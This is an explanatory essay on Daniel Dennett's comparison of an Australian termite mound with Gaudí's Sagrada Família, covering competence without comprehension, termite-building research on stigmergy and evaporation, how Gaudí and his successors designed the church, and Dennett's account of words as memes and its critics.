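# Dennett's termite castle and Sagrada Família: competence without comprehension

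## What are the two pictures, and what does Dennett argue from them?

The termite castle and the Sagrada Família are a pair of photographs that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) showed side by side in lectures from at least 2009. One shows a tall, spired mound that termites built in Australia. The other shows the church in Barcelona that the architect Antoni Gaudí designed. The two structures look remarkably alike. Dennett, who taught at Tufts University in Massachusetts and wrote mainly about minds and evolution, used the likeness to separate doing something well from understanding what one does or why it works, which people usually assume go together. He called skill that lacks such understanding "competence without comprehension". His main written statement of the argument is the 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*.

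Dennett gave one of the fuller versions of the comparison in a talk at a conference in Oxford in 2013. He said that termites build with no blueprint and no chain of command, and that even the queen directs nothing. Each termite responds to whatever is in front of it as its genes dispose it to, and together these responses produce the castle. He described Gaudí as nearly the reverse, a charismatic genius with manifestos and drawings who bossed underlings, who bossed underlings of their own. Dennett remarked that this was convenient for him because Gaudí came close to a caricature of the intelligent designer, by which he meant a human designer, not a god.

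Dennett made the comparison in much the same way elsewhere. Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017) quotes the book's shortest version of the termite point, that there is "no architect termite". In an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), he described the church as "top-down, with a charismatic boss who thought it out in advance".

Dennett called a device of this kind an "intuition pump", meaning a short story or image that draws a gut judgement out of an audience. He coined the term in 1980 to criticise John Searle's Chinese room, a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Later he used the term for his own inventions too. The judgement an intuition pump draws out may be sound, or it may come from a detail that shouldn't matter, so Dennett advised people to "turn the knobs" by changing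 the details one at a time to see whether the judgement changes.

The photographs fit that description well. An audience doesn't need a definition of understanding to feel that Gaudí had it and the termites did not, or to notice that the two outlines don't show the difference. The resemblance makes the point quick to grasp, but the argument depends on it less than it first seems to. A termite mound that looked like a haystack would be just as good an example of building without a plan.

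### Darwin, Turing and reasons that nobody has

*Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett's paper from a January 2009 colloquium, traces the idea behind the pictures to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Its title comes from Robert MacKenzie, a hostile critic of Darwin, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine and yet "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie thought this absurd, but Dennett thought it was true and an accurate summary of natural selection. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and after enough generations eyes and wings evolve without any mind that knows what an eye is for.

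Turing's version concerns arithmetic. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job. Hundreds of people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, did scientific and engineering calculations by hand, and they knew what arithmetic was. Turing saw in 1936 that the work did not require this knowledge. A human computer's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the person's current "state of mind", so a machine that passes from one internal state to another by fixed rules can do the same sums without error. Dennett adapted MacKenzie's sentence to this case, writing that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

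Both ideas reverse the older view that good design comes from prior understanding. Dennett, following Darwin and Turing, argued that understanding comes late, as something that mindless processes eventually produce. He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning", adopting as a compliment a phrase that MacKenzie had used as an insult.

Dennett spoke of reasons for the termite castle's shape even though no one planned it. He called such a reason a "free-floating rationale", meaning a reason why a trait or behaviour is useful, which nobody needs to have in mind, including the creature that benefits. An early example, from a 1983 article, is the ground-nesting bird that drags a wing as if it were broken when a predator comes near, which draws the predator away from the chicks. The full rationale covers what the predator wants, what it would see as an easy catch, and how an apparently broken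 wing would mislead it. Dennett doubted that any bird thinks this through, and thought it more likely that the bird just feels a sudden urge to do its odd dance. But the dance evolved because it fools predators, and that is the reason for it whether or not anyone ever works it out. In *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a short summary of his book, Dennett (2018) wrote that such reasons "exist independently of any reasoners".

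According to *Mental Evolution* (2017), a philosopher's review, the photographs appear in the book's third chapter, which is about the origin of reasons, just before the chapter on Darwin and Turing. Dennett argues that there are reasons for the elaborate shapes of both the mound and the church, but that Gaudí, unlike the termites, could also represent his reasons, reflect on them and improve them.

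It is debatable whether both of these should be called "reasons". *Mental Evolution* treats Dennett's usage as more of a recommendation than the conclusion of an argument, which seems fair. In *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, Benzon (2015) accepts that the bird deceives without knowing it, but objects to adding the noun "rationale". On his view, the rationale is a concept in the heads of the people watching, and it corresponds to a pattern in how birds and predators interact, so there is no need for a separate, free-floating rationale. In a 2014 article that Benzon quotes, Dennett replied to worries like this that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than numbers or centres of gravity. Asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists to calculate them. The two sides disagree about what sort of thing a reason is, but neither side thinks the termites have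 a plan, and the argument from the photographs is compatible with either view.

### The argument in two steps

*Mental Evolution* defines "competence" as the ability to achieve a goal, such as finding food or solving an equation. "Comprehension" is the kind of understanding people have, which means grasping the principles that explain why something is the way it is.

1. The mound and the church look alike, but one came from insects with no plan and the other from an architect who thought it out beforehand. So a well-made product does not show, by itself, that its maker understood it.
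2. Gaudí's brain is in some ways like a termite colony. It contains billions of neurons, each with less of a clue than a termite, and none of them is in charge. So design by someone who understands is itself in need of explanation.

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an impressive product must have a maker who understands it, and the termites are one if they really do build without a plan. The example shows only that we can't infer a maker's understanding from the quality of the work alone. It doesn't show that Gaudí's understanding played no part in his work, or that the maker of the next impressive object lacks understanding.

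We can't tell from a performance alone whether there is comprehension behind it. *Mental Evolution* gives the example of a chick that pesters its mother for food. The chick looks quite clever, but the biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that it responds in the same way to almost anything of roughly the size and shape of her beak. The begging works very well in an ordinary nest, and only a change in the circumstances revealed how rigid it was. With an architect, we can also ask why he did it that way.

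The two structures are also alike only in outline, since a church's towers and a mound's spires do different jobs. In the January 2009 paper, Dennett had instead compared the underwater food sieve of a caddis fly larva with a lobster trap. Both harvest food from water, and similar reasons explain their features. That pair probably makes a better argument, though it is much less striking on a slide. Dennett also allowed that some features of the lobster trap may have come from blind trial and error by trap-makers over the centuries, which is easy to forget when looking at the Gaudí picture. So what a human makes doesn't always show what the maker understood, either.

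The New Statesman review (2017) raised two puzzles that follow if building without understanding works as well as the termite castle suggests. One is why the intelligent kind of design came about at all, when the unintelligent kind works so well. The other is how a process without intelligence produced intelligent designers.

Dennett was leading up to that second puzzle. In Tufts Now's *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2020), he contrasted the insects with the architect, but then said that "Gaudi’s brain is more like a termite colony than you might expect." He described its neurons as "individually myopic and more clueless than termites or ants". The puzzle is how a great many of them could add up to a Gaudí, a Shakespeare or a Turing.

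Dennett's argument assumes that Gaudí's mind was nothing more than the activity of his brain, which the photographs do not show. If that is true, and if no neuron in his brain understood anything about churches, then parts that understand nothing can make up a whole that does. Someone who believes that the mind is more than the brain will reject the assumption, and a picture of a termite mound gives them no reason to reconsider. Dennett defended the assumption partly by precedent. The other abilities that life needs turn out to be built from unliving, uncomprehending parts, and he asked why comprehension should be the only exception. This counts somewhat against the doubters but does not prove them wrong. He called people who resist Turing's inversion, including Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, "mind creationists", but the label is not evidence for either side.

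The comparison doesn't show that a brain works the way a colony does. It covers only two features, the cluelessness of the parts and the absence of a boss among them. A brain could have both and still contain regions that steer other regions in a way that nothing in a termite mound does. The comparison also doesn't explain how clueless parts can produce a mind that understands. Dennett's answer was that human culture supplies brains with words and other thinking tools, but that is a separate theory with its own evidence, and one could accept the puzzle and reject the theory. According to the New York Review of Books, he acknowledged that much of the book is conjecture.

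In *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, Dennett (2013) applied the same comparison to consciousness. Most people will say that it isn't like anything to be a termite colony. But a human brain is made of 100 billion or so neurons, each "dumber than a termite". If having dumb parts were enough to show that a colony isn't conscious, it would show the same about a brain. Most people may still be right about the colony, but they need a better reason.

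Dennett cared more about Gaudí's brain than about the termites. Few people need persuading that insects lack blueprints. On their own, though, the pictures contrast the termites' instinct with Gaudí's genius, which makes Gaudí look like an exception to Darwin's inversion, a case where understanding came first. Comparing his brain to the colony removes that exception. This comparison is also central to the book. *Mental Evolution* quotes its opening questions, "How come there are minds?" and how minds can ask and answer that question. The closing summary, which Bownds (2017) reproduces in *Termite castles, human minds, and Daniel Dennett*, returns to the puzzle of brains with billions of neurons and no "top-down control system".

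### How the pair travelled

The earliest dated report of the two photographs together is *Termites and Towers*, a blog post by someone who heard Dennett speak at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, in November 2009. It describes a slide with the termite colony on the left and Gaudí's church on the right, and gives Dennett's commentary: "The termite has no boss. None of them understands what they have built." According to the same notes, Dennett was already applying the comparison to the brain, telling the audience that human brains are more like termite castles than like Turing's computers.

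One reader commented under the post that Gaudí took inspiration from natural forms, particularly nests and anthills, and that the slide therefore showed intelligent design imitating an unplanned pattern. If that is right, the likeness is partly due to copying and is not just a coincidence, but the contrast between the two ways of building remains.

An undated set of slides, *Tools making tools*, apparently from another of Dennett's lectures, shows how he liked to build up to his question. A slide reading "Compare" is followed by the termites, then Gaudí, then two slides of living neurons. The question comes after these: "How do you get a Gaudì mind out of a termite-colony brain?"

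In a 2013 talk at Oxford, Dennett put the number of neurons in the brain at 100 billion. Later in the talk he joked that each listener had 200 million termites between the ears, then gave the number of neurons as 200 billion. The usual estimate is now about 86 billion, but his argument doesn't depend on which figure is right.

The images reached a wider public after the book came out in February 2017. That November, the biologist Richard Dawkins posted Fiona Stewart's photograph of a termite castle online. Dennett kept using both pictures himself, and opened a lecture at East Tennessee State University with them on 7 February 2019, according to the student newspaper there (East Tennessean's *Dennett talks intelligent design* (2019)).

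In the book's last pages, which Bownds quotes at length, Dennett uses the termite castle again, this time without Gaudí. He takes up the economist Paul Seabright's comparison of a whole civilisation to a termite castle, with humans in the place of the termites. Both are the work of vast numbers of individuals, and much of the good design in both came about over generations without anyone intending it. Dennett thought the comparison failed in one respect, because human cooperation depends on trust and on people's ability to give each other reasons, while termite cooperation is "almost mindless".

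## Were the termites clueless, and was Gaudí in full command?

Dennett's comparison depends on the claims that termites build with no plan of the mound and that Gaudí thought the church out in advance. Biologists largely support the first, though they still disagree about what makes a termite drop its soil in one place rather than another. The second needs more correction, because Gaudí sometimes used physical forces to determine a shape, and other people built most of the church after he died.

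### How a mound goes up without a plan

In some fungus-growing species, workers about a centimetre long build nests up to seven metres high. Perna and Theraulaz, in *When social behaviour is moulded in clay*, a 2017 review of how ants and termites build, think it unlikely that any individual has a view of the whole nest. They credit Pierre-Paul Grassé with the first detailed explanation of how the work is coordinated, a mechanism he named "stigmergy" in 1959. A termite comes across something in the structure that prompts it to act, such as a small heap of soil, and adds a pellet. The taller heap is a slightly different prompt for the next termite that passes, which adds another pellet. The termites don't need to exchange messages, because each one responds to what the others have left behind.

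Perna and Theraulaz add that termites also respond to physical and chemical gradients that existed before building began, to crowding, and to their own memory. So termites are not quite as "clueless" as Dennett suggests, but remembering something about where they have been is very different from picturing a mound.

The older explanation of what prompts termites to build is a "cement pheromone", a scent in the building material. The physiologist J. Scott Turner, who has studied mound-building termites in southern Africa since the late 1980s, describes it in *Homeostasis, complexity, and the problem of biological design*. A termite glues down a grain of soil with scented saliva. The scent attracts other termites, which add more grains and more scent until the pile becomes a pillar or a wall. Building stops when the scent fades.

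This would neatly explain why small heaps grow, but the evidence for it is weak. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, point out that workers recognise freshly laid material but may only be reacting to the general smell of their colony. There is better evidence that the queen of one African species gives off a scent that guides workers as they build the chamber around her. If so, she influences the building, though not by giving orders.

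Facchini and colleagues tested whether termites would build without any scent in the material. They put groups of 50 workers and 5 soldiers of *Coptotermes gestroi*, a wood-eating species from South-East Asia, into dishes that each held a disk of damp clay five centimetres across. They scattered loose pellets on the clay, having heated them to 100°C for an hour to destroy any chemical marks. Sixteen dishes had two small clay pillars in the middle, eleven had a low clay wall, and six had neither. A camera took a picture every 20 seconds for at least a day.

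The termites picked up pellets from all over the disk, but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and along the disk's edge. Crowding doesn't explain this, since termites spent relatively little time in those places. A pillar's tip is both its highest point and its most sharply curved, so the pillars couldn't be used to separate the effects of height and curvature. The top of the wall is the same height all the way along but curves most sharply at its two ends, and in 7 of the 11 wall experiments the termites concentrated their pellets there. This favours curvature, though not overwhelmingly. The team also ran a computer model on 3D scans of the same dishes. The model responded only to the curvature of the surface, and it put new material in much the same places as the termites did.

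The termites built at the edge of the disk, which was puzzling because the edge was almost flat. Wet clay met dry plastic there, so Facchini and colleagues proposed that termites respond to how fast water evaporates from a surface. This would explain the edge as well as the pillars.

Water evaporates faster where a damp surface curves more sharply, because of how vapour diffuses. Very close to the surface, water vapour spreads by diffusion, and in steady conditions the humidity *h* obeys Laplace's equation, ∇²*h* = 0. For a damp ball of radius *R*, the solution at distance *r* from the centre is *h* = *h*(air) + [*h*(surface) − *h*(air)] × *R*/*r*. Humidity at the surface falls at a rate of [*h*(surface) − *h*(air)]/*R*, so a ball with half the radius loses water twice as fast from each patch of its surface. The same effect occurs at the tip of a pillar. The team calculated that the humidity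 gradient on the wall was only about 30% stronger at the top corners than along the rest of the top edge, which may be why the termites' choices varied more there.

The team then wetted the clay in dishes without termites with a saturated solution of sodium bicarbonate, which leaves the most salt where water evaporates fastest. The salt collected at the disk's edge and on the tops of the pillars and walls, very close to where termites had been busiest in the other dishes.

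Facchini and colleagues rule out a cement pheromone as the guide to where building starts, because the termites built readily with unscented pellets. They say pheromones may still help gather termites in one place. They add that in a drier nest, the moisture in a fresh pellet could lead termites to add more pellets there, which would be very hard to distinguish from the effect of a scent. Species may also differ. In an article for The Conversation, Turner reports that workers of some species pay more attention to chemical cues from nestmates, and others to water in the soil.

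These experiments show that a rule about the few millimetres around a termite's head can organise the start of a structure, which is the part of Dennett's claim that people find hardest to believe. They don't explain a five-metre castle. They covered the first day or so of building by 50 workers, from a species that nests underground in colonies of 100,000 to 4 million, and Facchini and colleagues expect termites in the wild to follow more complex rules.

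### The termite, the colony and natural selection

Turner thinks local rules are only part of the explanation. The termite he studies, *Macrotermes michaelseni*, lives in an underground nest and builds a mound above it that works as a sort of lung. The colony grows a fungus that digests wood for it, and the fungus uses most of the oxygen. Turner measured oxygen in nests of three sizes and found the same level in all three, even though bigger colonies use much more. Bigger colonies build taller mounds, which in his account catch stronger wind and so bring in more air.

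He also scraped a whole mound away with a front-end loader. The termites in the nest below rebuilt it in its former shape within 90 days, including a spire that pointed towards the sun's average zenith. They repair smaller damage in stages. Disturbed air brings workers up from the nest within minutes to pile soil in many places at once, most heavily near the hole. Over the following weeks they take down the rough edges and carry the soil to the surface, until the passages are smooth again.

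Turner therefore argues that stigmergy cannot be the whole explanation. Many kinds of termite build by stigmergy, but only a few produce anything like the *Macrotermes* mound. He thinks the missing element is homeostasis, the active work living things do to keep their internal conditions steady. He believes homeostasis brings a real purposefulness into evolution, which nobody can derive from the individual termites. He accepts that some might call this a "skyhook", Dennett's mocking term for a source of design with nothing to support it.

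Turner's comparison between species shows that stigmergy is not enough on its own, but the additional mechanism he describes is ordinary. A large fungus garden uses up oxygen and gives off heat, termites tend to rework places they find uncomfortable, and the mound is the result. Turner reports that when a colony starts an extra fungus garden away from the main nest, a small extra mound always rises over it. This is to be expected if termites respond to local conditions, and would be odd if the colony were following a design for one mound. So Dennett can accept that the colony regulates its surroundings, because it could do so without any representation of the mound.

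Turner goes further in The Conversation and attributes to the colony a "collective mind" as real as a human one. If someone drills a hole in a mound, a few blind termites find it after about ten minutes and start a wall, and more join until they have sealed it. Larger repairs can take longer than a worker's life of about six weeks. He also describes individual differences, such as "initiators" that start building and physically prod idle nestmates into joining. After watching termites queue to groom one another, he concluded that they have wants and are not little robots.

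Termites may want things such as a drink, and if they do, they may have minds of some sort, which would make "mindless" the wrong word. But wanting a drink doesn't involve knowing what a mound is for, and Dennett's argument requires only that termites lack this knowledge. In the book's last pages, which Bownds reproduces, he words the point more carefully than in his lectures, placing the castle's excellence "quite beyond the nervous systems of its inhabitants". In his 2013 Oxford talk, he also granted that colonies as a whole behave quite cleverly.

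The robotics researcher Radhika Nagpal takes a position between the two men. *Collective Mind in the Mound* (Margonelli, 2014) reports that Nagpal thinks single termites react without thinking, while the group shows a kind of cognition, much as thinking arises from neurons that cannot think. Her team at Harvard built a small swarm of robots, modelled on termites, that puts up a structure with nobody directing the work. The robots are evidence that builders don't need to understand what they are building, although the people who wrote the robots' rules did understand it.

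The competence behind a mound could belong to the single termite, to the colony, or to the natural selection that gave termites their habits. A worker has only the modest competence to find soil, carry it and drop it in a suitable place. Only the colony can keep a nest supplied with air. Neither ability explains why termites have habits that produce a working mound when so many other habits would produce a useless heap. They have these habits because, over generations, colonies that built badly left fewer offspring. The entomologist John Wenzel, in Nautilus' *The Termite and the Architect* (2013), describes the insects' inborn behaviour as a baseline that natural selection can refine quickly.

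Paper wasps build nests of six-sided cells, but Wenzel noticed that a few workers occasionally built a five-sided one. Other workers tore it out, and the first wasp then put it back. He thought these cells were mistakes until he had measured enough of them to see that they fell where the nest was going to curve and needed strengthening. Neither the wasps that built these cells nor those that tore them out needed to know about the coming curve. It would also be wrong to credit the useful result to the one wasp that seemed to be getting it right.

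Turner has suggested the fungus as another candidate for the mound's builder. He speculates that its chemical signals influence how the termites build, and according to Margonelli it accounts for nearly 85% of the metabolism in the mound. If Turner is right, the builder is even less like an architect than Dennett said.

### How alike are the mound and the church?

Dennett's castle is Australian, and it was built by a different species from the ones in Turner's fieldwork and the clay dishes. There are nearly 3,000 termite species, and their mounds vary enormously. *Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025) includes photographs of very different mounds built by a single Australian species, *Nasutitermes triodiae*, at different stages of construction. With so many different mounds, it is not surprising that one looks like a famous church.

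Matt Shardlow, a British insect conservationist, suggested that the spires in the photograph might be hurried repairs. Turner describes termites building roughly and then smoothing the work for weeks. If the Australian termites do the same, Shardlow's suggestion is conceivable, but it remains a guess. If he is right, the spires that make the mound look like a church may not be useful to the termites. That would weaken Dennett's claim that there are good reasons for the mound's elaborate shape, but it wouldn't show that the termites had a plan.

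The function of the mounds is clearer, at least in outline. They let gas in and out and help keep the nest's temperature steady. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues cite an estimate that a colony of two million termites needs about 240 litres of oxygen a day. They also report that nest temperatures vary by 4°C or less over a day, while the air outside varies by up to 20°C. Turner, however, credits the surrounding soil, not the mound, with keeping the temperature steady in the nests he studied.

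Researchers disagree about what moves the air. Turner thinks it is mainly the wind, but the most widely accepted explanation is now the sun, and direct measurements of airflow support it. By day the sun warms the air in channels near the mound's surface, which rises and draws cooler air out of the nest. At night the surface channels become cooler than the nest and the flow reverses. In the wedge-shaped mounds of Australia's magnetic termites, gases mostly just diffuse.

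The church's towers do none of this. They hold bells and represent the apostles, the evangelists, Mary and Jesus. Similarity of shape alone can mislead even an expert. According to Nautilus, the architect Mick Pearce designed the Eastgate Centre, a large office and shopping complex in Harare that opened in 1996, on the theory that termite mounds are air conditioners driven by the colony's heat. The building stayed cool at a fraction of the usual cost, but Turner's measurements showed that the mounds he studied don't work that way. Pearce had inferred a function from a shape, and people who see the photographs may do the same.

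The termite castle and the Sagrada Família have different functions. This doesn't affect Dennett's contrast between the two ways of building, but it means the two structures aren't an example of a mindless process and an intelligent one solving the same problem equally well.

### How Gaudí worked

Gaudí liked to design with models, and the best known was for another church, at the Colònia Güell outside Barcelona. Minutillo's *An End in Sight for a Centuries-Old Building Project?* describes it as an adjustable web of string hung with small bags of birdshot. A hanging string can only pull, so it settles into a curve that is in tension along its whole length. Turned upside down, the same curve gives an arch that is entirely in compression, which suits stone and brick because they are strong in compression. A uniform chain hangs in a catenary, *y* = *a* cosh(*x*/*a*), where *a* depends on how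 tightly the chain is stretched. In Gaudí's model, the bags of shot stood for the loads the building would carry and pulled the strings into the right curves for them. If he moved a string or changed a weight, the whole web settled into a new balance.

So gravity determined the curves, without any understanding. Like the termites, Gaudí relied on a process that reaches a good form without a plan. But he chose the loads, knew why the shape of a hanging string makes a sound arch when turned upside down, and could reject a result he disliked. A termite that drops its pellet where the clay dries fastest does none of those things. Using a mindless process as a tool takes understanding, though not the kind in which the architect has the finished form in mind before work begins.

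Gaudí didn't start from nothing at the Sagrada Família, either. Minutillo notes that he had to work within an existing Gothic Revival plan in the shape of a Latin cross. He also borrowed from nature. According to Sagrada Família's *Who were the real models on the Nativity façade?* (2025), sculptors of the time made plaster moulds of objects, animals and plants, but hid the practice because they thought it diminished their achievement. The article's title indicates that the figures on the façade had real models.

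This partly supports the reader of *Termites and Towers* who objected that the slide shows design imitating nature. But casting a plant in plaster is not evidence that anyone copied a termite mound, and even a copyist has to decide what to copy and how to use it.

Gaudí worked from geometry rather than improvising. Barcelona City Council quotes him as saying "I calculate everything, I'm a geometer", and describes how he designed columns and other forms using geometrical ratios. That regularity mattered later because other people could learn it.

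### A church without its architect

Gaudí died in June 1926 with most of the church unbuilt. Ten years later, at the start of the Spanish Civil War, anarchists attacked the site. *Building* dates the attack to 20 July 1936, when they burnt drawings, photographs and letters and smashed the models. They came back to dynamite the only standing façade, but either they failed or someone talked them out of it.

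Gaudí's followers gathered what documents and pieces of plaster they could, and the church now keeps these as Sagrada Família's *Documentation Fonds*. They also had earlier photographs of the models, plans published in a devotional magazine, and transcripts of Gaudí's conversations, according to Ara's *33 things you might not have known about the Sagrada Família*. From 1979 to 2016 the New Zealand architect Mark Burry worked to interpret the fragments and continue the design with digital tools, according to Ara's *From sandbags to NASA's 'software'*. The builders also turned to steel and concrete, whose greater strength let them keep Gaudí's slender sections while meeting regulations introduced some ninety years after him. The first section of the vaults became visible in 1993. An undated notice from Sagrada Família put the church at 70% complete, with work continuing on the tower of Jesus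 and the Glory façade.

Any recent photograph of the church therefore shows much that Gaudí never saw and some things he didn't design, including Josep Maria Subirachs's sculptures on the Passion façade. How much of the rest is his design is a matter of judgement. Jordi Bonet, the chief architect for many years, said that anyone who studied Gaudí's geometry carefully would "almost undoubtedly reach the same solutions". Bonet had an obvious interest in believing this, but the claim is reasonable for rules of geometry and less so for sculpture.

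The later work resembles stigmergy in one way, since each generation builds on what the last one left. But the architects asked what the fragments were for, worked out what Gaudí had been trying to do, argued about it, and changed the materials when they had a reason to. Termites don't need to know what a mound was for to rebuild it after a front-end loader has removed it.

Dennett had a partial defence against all this, because he admitted that his Gaudí was close to a caricature, and in the Oxford talk he called the church "would-be" intelligent design. He was less careful in the Genetic Literacy Project interview, where he presented it as fact that Gaudí was a boss who thought it all out in advance, which is historically wrong, or at best half true.

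Dennett's argument survives the correction, because its claim that good work doesn't prove understanding depends on the termites, not on Gaudí. The contrast between them also holds, in a narrower form. Builders can understand what they are doing without a complete plan or absolute authority, although Dennett's slide gives Gaudí all three as if they were a single thing. After 1936, the church's builders had no complete plan and no Gaudí to give orders, but they still understood what they were building.

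## How can a brain made of mindless cells come to understand?

Dennett's answer is that a human brain gets a lot of help from outside. Other animals have what he called bare brains, an idea he borrowed from his former student Bo Dahlbom. People fill theirs with learned thinking tools, such as words, numbers, maps and methods, that let them do things a brain couldn't do by itself. On this view, Gaudí's brain, which was like a termite colony, became a mind largely through what he had learned from other people.

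This would merely move the puzzle if every thinking tool needed an inventor who already understood a great deal. In his summary of the book, Dennett accepts that clever people designed some of them, such as calculus, statistics and microscopes. But he argues that nobody invented words, the most important tools of all, or chose to adopt them after seeing how useful they would be. He says words spread like viruses, "almost unnoticed by their hosts".

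### Words first, understanding later

Dennett called words "memes", Richard Dawkins's term for ways of behaving that spread by imitation. He told Tufts Now that this part of the book was the hardest to write and the most controversial. His argument relies on a definition of natural selection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which Thomas Nagel quotes in his review for The New York Review of Books. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary in ways that affect how much they reproduce and that their offspring inherit. The definition doesn't mention genes, so it can apply to words. Words vary, some catch on better than others, and learners copy the ones they hear. A word doesn't have to benefit its speakers to spread. In his 2013 Oxford talk, Dennett compared some pieces of culture to the cold virus, which benefits only itself.

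In the same talk, Dennett described how a child learns a word. The first time the child hears it, it is only a sound in some situation. The second time, the sound is familiar, and perhaps the situation is too. According to research by Deb Roy that he cited, the child starts trying to say the word after hearing it five or six times. The child gradually learns what it means through use.

Dennett then asked his audience to repeat "mundify the epigastrium". They did it perfectly, though he was confident that none of them knew what it meant. Next he made a noise that varied just as much but contained no recognisable speech sounds, and nobody could repeat it. Speakers of a language sort what they hear into a small set of standard sounds, or phonemes, and correct small slips without noticing. This lets them pass on a phrase accurately without understanding it. Dennett's theory needs something like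 this because it holds that culture built up before people understood it, which could hardly have happened if every copy had been a little worse than the last.

A word can also be useful before its user understands it. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck gives the example of a hammer in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018). Someone who keeps hearing "hammer" when people use an object of a certain shape to join wood will start to notice what those occasions have in common. And someone who says "hammer" to a carpenter will get a better joint than they could have imagined, however little they know about hammers.

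Explaining a mind like Gaudí's takes much more. Language lets people discuss what isn't present, store knowledge outside their heads and examine their own thoughts. In a passage that Bownds reproduces, Dennett added an idea from the ethologist David McFarland. An animal that showed its state to every rival would be easy to exploit, so one that communicates strategically needs to represent its own aims in a way that it can keep private or misreport. If it also has words, it can begin to consider its reasons instead of just behaving according to them. People could then design things on purpose, including more thinking tools.

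Dennett also speculated that as culture entered human brains, some neurons regained a little of the independence of their single-celled ancestors. He called these "feral neurons." He told the Oxford audience that the idea might not amount to anything, and the rest of his account does not depend on it.

### Understanding in degrees

Lindeman's review *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018) describes how Dennett sorted creatures into four kinds. A "Darwinian" creature is born with fixed behaviour. A "Skinnerian" creature tries things and repeats whatever works. A "Popperian" creature first tests actions in an inner model of the world, and so avoids some mistakes. A "Gregorian" creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses thinking tools from its culture. Dennett thought only humans were fully Gregorian.

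Dennett declined to say where on this scale comprehension begins. Big Think quotes him as saying there is "no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found". A small child "sorta understands" her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor". She may know that he looks after ill people but not what a medical degree is. Adults, too, only partly understand much of what they say.

A blogger objects in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2013) that there is no comprehension below some threshold, and that circuits are not "sorta" anything. That may well be right about circuits, but it doesn't refute the claim that comprehension comes in degrees. No particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet a man with no hair is bald. Understanding may likewise have no exact starting point, and a termite may still have no understanding of what a mound is for.

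### Termites, boats and Gaudí on one diagram

In the 2013 talk, Dennett used a cube-shaped diagram, adapted from one of Godfrey-Smith's, that shows these degrees better than the photographs do. Its three axes represent how much comprehension a process involves, whether control is local or global, and whether the search for a good design is random or directed. Blind trial and error belongs in the bottom corner, and human designers such as Gaudí, Turing and Picasso belong in the opposite one.

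Dennett's example of human work near the bottom corner comes from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that builders of Breton fishing boats copy the boats that come back. Dennett thought the same was true of Polynesian canoes. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that half of an island's canoes have a hull that survives 90% of voyages and the other half have one that survives 80%. If the islanders replace lost canoes by copying any that survive, the better hull's expected share after *n* voyages is about 0.9ⁿ/(0.9ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ). That is 53% after one voyage, 76% after ten and 91% after twenty. Nobody has to know which hull is better, or even that there are two kinds, because canoes with the worse hull are lost more often and so get copied less. The builders may have theories about boats, and good ones will speed up the improvement a little. Dennett would then move the builders slightly away from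 the bottom corner.

Dennett put the termite castle "somewhere in the middle ground", even though termites surely understand less than boatbuilders do. He probably did so because of the search axis. A termite doesn't build at random, because it follows habits that natural selection already produced through blind search. Dennett gave only rough positions, so the entries below are one way to fill in his diagram.

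| Process | Comprehension | Control | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection of termites' habits | None | Local | Random |
| Termites building a mound | None, or very little | Local | Guided by inherited habits |
| Copying the boats that return | Little needed | Local | Mostly random |
| Gaudí designing a church | High | Mostly global | Directed |

Three axes are useful because the qualities can vary independently. The architects who continued the work after Gaudí's death understood a great deal, but no single person controlled the design from start to finish. Culture's position in the cube can also change over time. Dennett's example was the word "meme", which Dawkins meant for things that spread without an author but people now use for jokes they design to go viral.

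In *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025), the psychologist Edward Wasserman thinks Dennett still gives human designers too much credit for foresight. He cites a study of 470 violins whose sound holes changed gradually over centuries from simple circles to the familiar f-shape, which makes the instrument more powerful. The researchers suggested that small accidents of craftsmanship produced the variations and that makers kept the ones that worked. He also cites a study of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, which concluded that Picasso drew many variants of each figure and chose between them later.

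The violins seem similar to the boats, but gradual change doesn't prove that the makers lacked insight, since someone who understands an instrument may still alter it cautiously. Picasso is a weaker example because, although he may not have known how the painting would turn out, choosing a sketch because it suits the painting takes a kind of judgement that the sea doesn't have.

### Did Dennett give minds too little credit?

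The philosopher David Papineau made the opposite complaint in his 2017 Times Literary Supplement review, *Competence without comprehension*. He objected that Dennett left people's understanding of how to achieve their ends almost entirely out of the history of technology. Most social scientists, he wrote, think advanced culture depends on that understanding. Separately, he rejected Dennett's view that consciousness is an illusion. The two then exchanged two rounds of letters in the same publication.

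One of their disagreements was about zebras. According to the biologist Jerry Coyne's *A philosophical catfight in the TLS* (2017), Dennett held that a human running from a predator can understand why, while a zebra runs from instinct or from some kind of learning without comprehension. A commenter on Coyne's post defended Dennett by saying that the zebra knows it is fleeing a lion but not how fleeing benefits its genes. This standard for comprehension is too high, since hardly any human before Darwin could have met it either.

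A fairer question is whether the zebra grasps that running is a way to avoid getting caught. The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can have its own reasons without having concepts. It shows this when it can separate means from ends, so that if one method fails it tries another for the same purpose. By that test, a zebra that can only bolt understands very little of what it is doing, and less than one that changes its method when the usual escape fails.

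Dennett's rule, which Clatterbuck quotes from the book, was not to credit an animal with comprehension if its competence can be explained without it. The rule is a sensible starting point, but it only justifies doubting that the zebra understands, not concluding that it doesn't. Papineau was also open to drawing a line between humans and other animals. In an earlier paper, *Human Minds*, he suggested that the line might lie in the ability to combine different kinds of information when making a decision.

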